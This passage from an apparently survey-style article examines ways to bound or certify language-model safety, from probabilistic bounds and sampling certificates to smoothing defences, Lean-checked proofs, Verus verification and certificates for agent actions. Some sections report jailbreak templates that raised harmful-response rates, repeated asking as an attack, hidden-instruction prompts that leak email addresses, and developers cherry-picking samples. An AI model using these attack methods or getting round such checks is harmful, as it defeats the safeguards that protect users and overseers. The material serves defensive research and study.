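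The sampling settings matter more. All the results in the table are for temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, with only the most likely tokens allowed, the same model had 9 open code prompts instead of 144, because the probability was spread over fewer responses. But a bound for one choice of settings doesn't apply to another, and anyone who downloads the weights can choose their own settings.

Longer responses are the main obstacle because the number of partial responses above the tolerance grows with length. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so Wadhwa and colleagues bounded only the short answer after each chain. They sampled 50 chains for each of 10 prompts per task. For one Qwen3 model, 164 of the 500 chains on code contained a draft that passed the oracle, but 80 of those chains were still followed by a risky final answer. In the cases they inspected, the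 draft stopped just before the line where the insecure code would go. The bounds hold for the sampled chains and give only statistical information about the others.

### Searching for rare violations

BEAVER examines probable responses first, so it may never reach a violation with a probability of one in a million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) directs the search towards bad responses instead. The method averages the network's internal numbers over some harmful responses and over some harmless ones, then subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. The search favours branches whose internal numbers point in the direction of this difference.

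This direction is only a rule of thumb, and a poor one would make the bound less useful. The bound would still be valid, because the search adds up the exact probabilities of the violations it finds, and the probability of harm is at least that total. Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B for the best ways to rob a bank, at temperature 0.4. Sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful response, which showed only that the probability of harm was probably below 10%. With the same budget, their search proved that it was at least 1.3 in a million.

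A lower bound on the probability of harm cannot show that a prompt is safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran this method on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, it proved 20 of them risky, while BEAVER proved 47 risky. But that comparison used a threshold of 10%, and the method is most useful for finding violations far rarer than that.

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) use a reduced tree like LLMChecker's to compare models that look equally safe, a method they call *bounded continuation analysis*. Under greedy decoding, four models refused all 100 harmful requests. Within the tree, the probability of a harmful continuation was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models, and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. A refusal under greedy decoding is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do when it samples.

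These trees are small, with at most 256 leaves each under the reported limits of two branches per step and eight tokens. A judge model therefore has to classify a response as harmful or not from only eight tokens. To test whether the figures predict harmful responses, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full responses to each of 540 prompts and used a different model to judge them. Prompts with higher figures tended to produce more harmful responses, with rank correlations from 0.53 to 0.73 depending on the model. The figures are therefore useful for deciding where to look for problems, but these correlations don't show that they are accurate estimates.

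The methods differ in how they treat the branches they leave out:

| Method | Branches left out | What the result is |
|---|---|---|
| LLMChecker | Go to an extra state and don't count | Lower bound on the event in question |
| Bounded continuation analysis | Go to an "unknown" state and don't count as harmful | Lower bound on harm |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Don't count as harmful | Lower bound on harm |
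| BEAVER | Count fully towards the gap between the bounds | Lower and upper bound |

LLMChecker and bounded continuation analysis could also give an upper bound by adding the probability of the extra state to the result. With only two branches per step, that bound might often be too high to be useful.

### Statistical certificates

Sampling can also give an upper bound on the probability of failure, if one accepts a small risk of error. Suppose 300 independent samples contain no failure. If the probability of failure were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, the probability is therefore below 1%. In general, *n* samples without a failure give the upper limit

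1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is about 3/*n*. To get the limit down to one in a million takes about 3 million samples.

This is the simplest case of the *Clopper–Pearson* method, published in 1934, which also handles samples that contain failures. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses it to bound the share of attacks that a judge model misses. It computes the bound from examples that were not used to write the judge's instructions, because the instructions might fit the examples they were based on too well. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which gives an upper limit of about 1.2% for 300 samples with no failures.

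The 95% means that someone who used the procedure many times would get a false limit at most 5% of the time, but they couldn't tell from a single result whether its limit was false. BEAVER's bounds don't carry this risk. Sampling, however, needs no access to the weights or the token probabilities, so it also works for a model behind a public service, and the length of the responses doesn't affect the formula.

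A checker can replay the 300 transcripts and run the oracle on each, but this doesn't show that the samples were random. A developer could have drawn 1,000 and kept the 300 best. One remedy is to agree on the random seeds in advance, so the developer can't choose which samples to report.

### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

The samples can also be prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing prompt distributions. The user creates a graph, for example of related questions, and a short program picks random paths through it and turns each into a conversation. Because the program draws every prompt independently from the same distribution, the Clopper–Pearson method applies. In one test, a model that reads images gave incorrect and unsafe driving advice for right turns in the rain with probability at least 90%.

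Chaudhary and colleagues also combine this approach with BEAVER, which replaces sampled responses with proved bounds for each prompt. They report with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses when given a prompt drawn from a distribution of adversarial prompts.

Wadhwa and colleagues did the same with their 300 prompts per task. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved 145 of the 300 address prompts risky, so with 95% confidence it would prove between 42.6% and 54.1% of the whole distribution risky. Only the lower figure also bounds the share of prompts that are actually risky, because some of the prompts it left undecided may be risky too.

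Such a certificate covers only the distribution it specifies. In the address test, that distribution was 10,000 prompts, built from 50 requests with 200 sets of hidden instructions for each. If real users write different prompts, the percentage is not guaranteed to hold for those prompts.

### When an adversary picks the prompt

A certificate for a distribution of prompts bounds the average probability of a harmful response, but an adversary doesn't draw prompts at random and needs only the worst one, which may also lie outside the distribution. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always produces a harmful response and the others never do. A random sample of 300 prompts misses the bad one 97% of the time. The resulting upper bound of 1% is correct, but an adversary who finds the bad prompt gets a harmful response every time.

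A bound for one prompt doesn't carry over to its rewordings either. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request without hostile intent can change the probability of harm by orders of magnitude. Kapoor and colleagues tried 18 *jailbreak* templates, which are standard wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. When the attacker could use the best template for each request, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful response rose from 0.004 to 0.907. Mistral-7B, by far the worst model on plain requests, reached only 0.782.

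An adversary can also get a harmful response by asking repeatedly. If each response to a prompt is harmful with probability 0.001, asking 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful response. A developer who expects this has to prove that the probability per response is much lower.

### Randomised smoothing

Protection against an adversary requires a guarantee for every prompt within some range. *Randomised smoothing* provides one by changing the system. It was developed for image classifiers, where the smoothed system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image has little effect on the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

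Adding Gaussian noise makes no sense for tokens, so *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides a random selection of the prompt's tokens before each of the model's votes on whether to refuse. Say a prompt has 20 tokens, each vote uses 5 of them, and 90% of the votes are to refuse. If an attacker replaces one token, 25% of the votes will include it. At worst all of these switch, which leaves at least 65% for refusal, still a majority. If the attacker replaces two tokens, about 45% of the votes will include at least one of them, so a majority for refusal is no longer guaranteed.

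The formula that Cheng and colleagues published certifies refusal against more replaced tokens than this argument allows. For the same vote, it would certify refusal against six, although about 87% of the votes would then include a replaced token, and all of those could switch. Their certified ranges therefore look too large. Their measured attack success rates don't depend on the formula. On Llama-3, the success rate of one type of automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2% with the defence.

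Even a correct certificate of this kind covers only a few replaced tokens, while an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt. Hiding more tokens lets the certificate cover more replacements, but the model then has to judge a request from a few scattered words, which Cheng and colleagues had to retrain it to do.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in the prompt. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because real attacks lose strength gradually. It replaces the assumption with a probability that the attack fails, based on measurements of two known attacks. This guarantee is more realistic, but a new attack might withstand character changes better than those two did.

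For models that also read images, smoothing still works on the image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the standard method needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input, which is impractical for large models. The paper studies how far one can reduce that number. Its guarantee covers only changes to the image, so an attacker can still change the text.

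## Certificates for a model's outputs instead of the model

Smoothing, sampling and bounds on probability all aim to establish properties of the model, so the results depend on its weights, its settings or the prompts people send it. The alternative is to treat the language model like the untrusted supplier in proof-carrying code, leaving the model unverified and requiring each output to come with evidence that a trusted checker accepts.

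Suppose a user asks a model for an inductive invariant to prove that the counter never equals 5. The model proposes "*x* is not 5", which the checker rejects, and then "*x* is even", which it accepts. The user now knows that the property holds, even if the model guessed the invariant.

The checker doesn't examine the model, so its work depends on the length of the output and not on the number of weights. Softmax, rounding and batch sizes don't matter either, because checking the output doesn't require repeating the computation that generated it. If a backdoor or an adversarial prompt makes the model write an invalid proof, a sound checker will still reject it.

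Checking each output doesn't prove that the model will ever produce one that passes. A model that always returns a blank page gets no false statement past the checker, but it is useless. The checker also tests only a formal statement, which may not express what the user meant. Some requests can't be stated formally at all, so the approach suits mathematics and software much better than advice or conversation.

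### Mathematical proofs checked in Lean

The strongest evidence that this works comes from mathematics. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, definitions, statements and proofs are all code. A program called the *kernel* checks each proof against its statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) points out that if a proof passes, it is guaranteed to establish its statement, so no one has to read the proof.

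In autumn 2026, AI systems produced proofs that hardly anyone could read in full. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November with help from the company's model Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and dozens of people recompiled it without finding an error. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts that Claude also turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean code in eleven days.

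Checking such a proof is mechanical, but it can require a powerful computer. In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes compiling the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof. His own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

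A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem, because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add new axioms. According to *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), unsound content can enter only through an axiom or a small number of such features, so a user can look for them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT did this for the Riemann hypothesis and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

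The kernel can have bugs too, and Xena mentions one that affected soundness. But two other checkers also accepted the Riemann proof, including an independent kernel written in Rust.

### What people had to judge about Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a mathematical object and that it has a property called a mass gap. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of existence. Its models had finished a written version on 9 September and a Lean version on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*.

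A committee of five outside experts examined the result. The Lean version has about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the written version has 1,147 pages and that the committee did not claim to fully understand it. The committee could still accept the proof because Lean had established that the formal theorem was true.

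The committee had to decide whether this theorem was the one OpenAI had announced, by comparing its definitions and statement with the standard ones. The proof was valid, but *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, statement of 25 November 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

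Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that this does not solve the existence half of the prize problem. The official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes proofs that obtain the theory as a limit by a general compactness argument, unless other techniques establish properties of that limit. Woit thinks this excludes OpenAI's proof. However, Jaffe sits on the committee that accepted the result, and Witten called it a very important milestone. The disagreement is about what the description's English wording requires, so Lean cannot settle it.

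The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a formal definition of it, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that definition. Similarly, people review each problem on Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems before it enters the benchmark, and a program then checks the solutions. Fixing the statement before anyone looks for a proof prevents the prover from choosing an easier statement.

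### Mistakes that a valid proof can hide

Some mistakes in a formal statement come to light when someone tries to prove it. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will compile.

The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. "Every number that is both even and odd is prime" has a valid proof, because there are no such numbers. In a long theorem, an impossible hypothesis like this may be hard to spot. The statement may also cover less than the reader assumes. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean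 code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more.

Reading the statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. His view is reasonable, since a random error in the definitions would probably make the theorem false, but the proof is weaker evidence than someone reading the definitions would provide.

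A Lean proof also doesn't show that the explanation published alongside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, although the expression is 1 there. When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who took the Lean code as a check on the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was correct.

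Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the theorem is certified, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper has to check it separately.

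### Programs and their proofs

Software is a natural next step because many properties of programs can be stated exactly. Verus verifies programs written in Rust. The programmer supplies the code, a specification and annotations such as loop invariants, and Verus uses a solver to check whether the annotations hold and the code meets the specification. Finding the annotations is the hard part, and language models can now find some of them.

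Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExVerus*, use the example of a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*:

```
i = 0, sum = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    sum = sum + i
```

The specification requires *sum* to end as *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Suppose a model generates the invariant *sum* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2. Every iteration of the loop preserves it, but the proof fails with the counterexample *n* = 3, *i* = 4, *sum* = 10. This state satisfies the invariant and the loop has stopped, but *sum* should be 6. The program never reaches this state, so the code is fine and the invariant is too weak. Adding *i* ≤ *n* to the invariant excludes the state and completes the proof.

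Verus rarely provides such a helpful counterexample. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, it generated a 7,083-line query, and the solver returned "unknown" with a 3,130-line log. ExVerus therefore has the language model write a much smaller query about the failed step, for instance with a list of only two numbers, and a solver finds the values. If the failure concerns a loop invariant, ExVerus inserts these values at the start of a single loop iteration and uses Verus to confirm that the invariant fails.

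The model then judges whether the program could reach the bad state. If so, the invariant is false and needs replacing; if not, it needs strengthening, as in the example. The model writes several repairs, and for invariant errors ExVerus keeps the one that excludes the most confirmed counterexamples. ExVerus repeats this for up to ten rounds. No mistake by the model can cause an invalid proof to be accepted, because Verus checks the final proof.

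The table shows how many tasks each method completed with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The simplest method only passes Verus's error messages back to the model. AutoVerus, an earlier system, adds handwritten advice for each type of error.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Error messages only | AutoVerus | ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | 146 | 83.6% | 75.3% | 88.4% |
| DafnyBench | 67 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
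| LCBench | 28 | 25.0% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| HumanEval | 68 | 29.4% | 27.9% | 41.2% |

With this model, counterexamples give only a modest gain over plain error messages, except on HumanEval, where ExVerus completed 28 tasks, compared with 20 for plain error messages. On LCBench the difference is a single task. The comparison with AutoVerus is slightly biased toward ExVerus because AutoVerus was designed for an older version of Verus. More recent language models would probably raise all these figures.

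These percentages measure how often the user gets a proof. The user knows when a method fails, which is not the case when a model only asserts that the code is correct. But the user has to trust Verus and its solver, which are much larger than the kernel of a proof assistant.

A model can also write both the program and its proof. The specification then matters more, because the model chooses the program. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. If the model writes the specification too, someone else has to read it.

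In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) try to guarantee that such a process ends. They divide it into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants and running the solver. If every attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average and the whole process takes 4/δ, or 20 attempts when δ = 0.2.

The calculation is correct, but the assumption about δ is doubtful. In this model, a failed attempt leads to another attempt at the same stage. If the code compiles but violates its specification, no invariant can prove it correct, so δ is 0 from then on. More than 90,000 simulated runs agreed with the formula, but they took the success probabilities as given, so they test only the arithmetic, not how language models behave. ExVerus's results suggest that δ varies widely between tasks. If each of its ten rounds had a 20% chance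 of completing the proof, it would fail on about 11% of tasks, but it failed on 71% of LCBench.

### Violations proposed by a model

A model can also look for counterexamples. *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) applies this to *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Nobody can correct a contract's code after deployment, so its owners want to find violations beforehand.

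Their example is a bank contract with one function that accepts deposits and another that pays out withdrawals. The property is that a successful withdrawal leaves every other user's balance unchanged. The property can fail even though the withdrawal code reduces only the caller's balance, because on a blockchain the caller can be another contract, and sending it money runs its code. Suppose contract A withdraws 10 units, and A's code responds to the payment by making contract B deposit 1 unit. B's balance rises from 0 to 1 before the withdrawal finishes, which violates the property.

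The Certora Prover, an existing verifier, wrongly reported that the property holds. Another verifier, SolCMC, returned "unknown" with one solver, and with a different solver it reported a violation but gave no counterexample. GPT-5 described the attack correctly in words. In earlier tests by the same research group, it judged such properties correctly about 92% of the time, but with no guarantee that any given answer was right. Turning the attack it described into a working one still took considerable human effort.

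In Neuroforger, the user writes the property as a test program with blanks for the attacker's contracts, transactions and numbers, and GPT-5 fills them in. Type checking then confirms that each blank contains something of the permitted kind, and running the test confirms that the violation occurs. If either check fails, the model gets the reason and tries again. A successful run shows that the property fails, although in the prototype the user still has to do the type checking by hand.

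If the model finds nothing, Neuroforger returns "true?" with a question mark, since a failed search is not a proof.

### Models trained to convince a verifier

Models ordinarily learn only to give correct answers. In *Models that prove their own correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed *self-proving models*, which also learn to prove that their answers are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that a fixed, manually specified verifier questions the trained model about each answer it gives.

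For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 outputs 6, along with the coefficients 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that 3 · 30 − 2 · 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left side of this equation, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The verifier can therefore check the answer with two divisions and a little arithmetic, without computing a greatest common divisor itself.

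By contrast, a model's 99% accuracy is an average over some collection of questions. About ten of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and the user can't tell which. An adversary could also choose questions that the model usually gets wrong. If a self-proving model convinces the verifier on 950 of 1,000 questions, the user can rely on all 950 answers and knows which 50 to discard. This 95% success rate is also an average, and it may be much lower for other questions, but the guarantee for each accepted answer stays the same.

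Some verifiers ask random questions and have a small chance of accepting a false answer. Their guarantee takes the form

Pr(the verifier accepts) ≤ ε for every false answer,

whatever strategy the model uses. This does not mean that at most a share ε of the accepted answers are false. If ε is one in a million and a model always gives false answers, about one in a million will get through, and every accepted answer will be false. In practice one can make ε so small that this hardly matters, for example by repeating the test with fresh random questions.

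The guarantee also assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, which is reasonable for a program but less so for a person reviewing a model's argument. It requires a verifier for the task, too. Verifiers exist for greatest common divisors and logical formulas, but nobody has one that can check whether a summary is fair.

### Retrieved claims and agent actions

More ordinary outputs include answers that a model bases on retrieved documents, which many systems produce, and actions that *agents* take, such as deleting files. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes Lean certificates for both.

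When an answer relies on retrieved documents, one program splits it into separate claims, and another judges whether each document supports or contradicts each claim. Koomullil gives the example of a medical recommendation that has 95% support but includes a claim contradicting the drug label the system itself had retrieved. A score that measures only support would miss the contradiction, so the certificate records support and contradiction separately. A Lean proof shows that the system withholds any answer in which the weight of contradicted claims exceeds a limit.

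The formal part is essentially arithmetic on these judgements. Lean can confirm that the contradicted claims have a total weight of 0.08, but not that a document contradicts a claim. The certificates list such assumptions as named *oracles*. Five of the framework's oracles concern matters that no proof covers, including whether one text paraphrases another, whether the split into claims is right and whether a document supports a claim. Koomullil states that the framework doesn't try to establish that a diagnosis is correct.

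How well the certificates work therefore depends on the oracles. In a test on questions about retrieved documents, the system caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler method based on text similarity wrongly blocked 26.6% when set to catch as many. Koomullil revised the hypotheses during the study, so the result needs to be repeated on other data. Even if it holds, the system would still pass an answer that agrees with a false document.

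For agents, each action has a precondition and a postcondition. A rule for deleting a file might require that the file be inside a certain folder. The model proposes an action, and a small program permits it only if Lean can confirm the conditions. These proofs are completely formal and depend on no axioms. In a test with deliberately unsafe actions, the system blocked 67% of them, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but Koomullil's target was 95%. TheAI system let the other third through because the conditions did not describe what was unsafe about them. It was possible to see from the log which conditions to extend, but someone has to foresee or observe each kind of harm before a condition can exclude it.

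### Proofs that a given model was run

Cryptography offers a different kind of certificate, which people sometimes confuse with these. A company can publish a *commitment* to a model's weights, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each response, it can supply a proof that the model with those weights produced that output from the given input. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, the user learns nothing else about the weights.

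Such a proof shows that the company did not substitute a cheaper model or edit the response, but not that the response is true or safe. If the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 7, the company can prove that the model gave this answer, and the proof is no harder to produce than one for the correct answer, 6.

These proofs could, however, make counterexamples more useful. Outsiders can't replay a transcript of a harmful response without the weights. If the transcript came with a cryptographic proof, anyone could confirm that the committed model produced the response, and then run the oracle on it. The proof would have to cover the network's arithmetic, the sampling step and the choice of random numbers. Otherwise, the company could generate many responses and present only the one it preferred.
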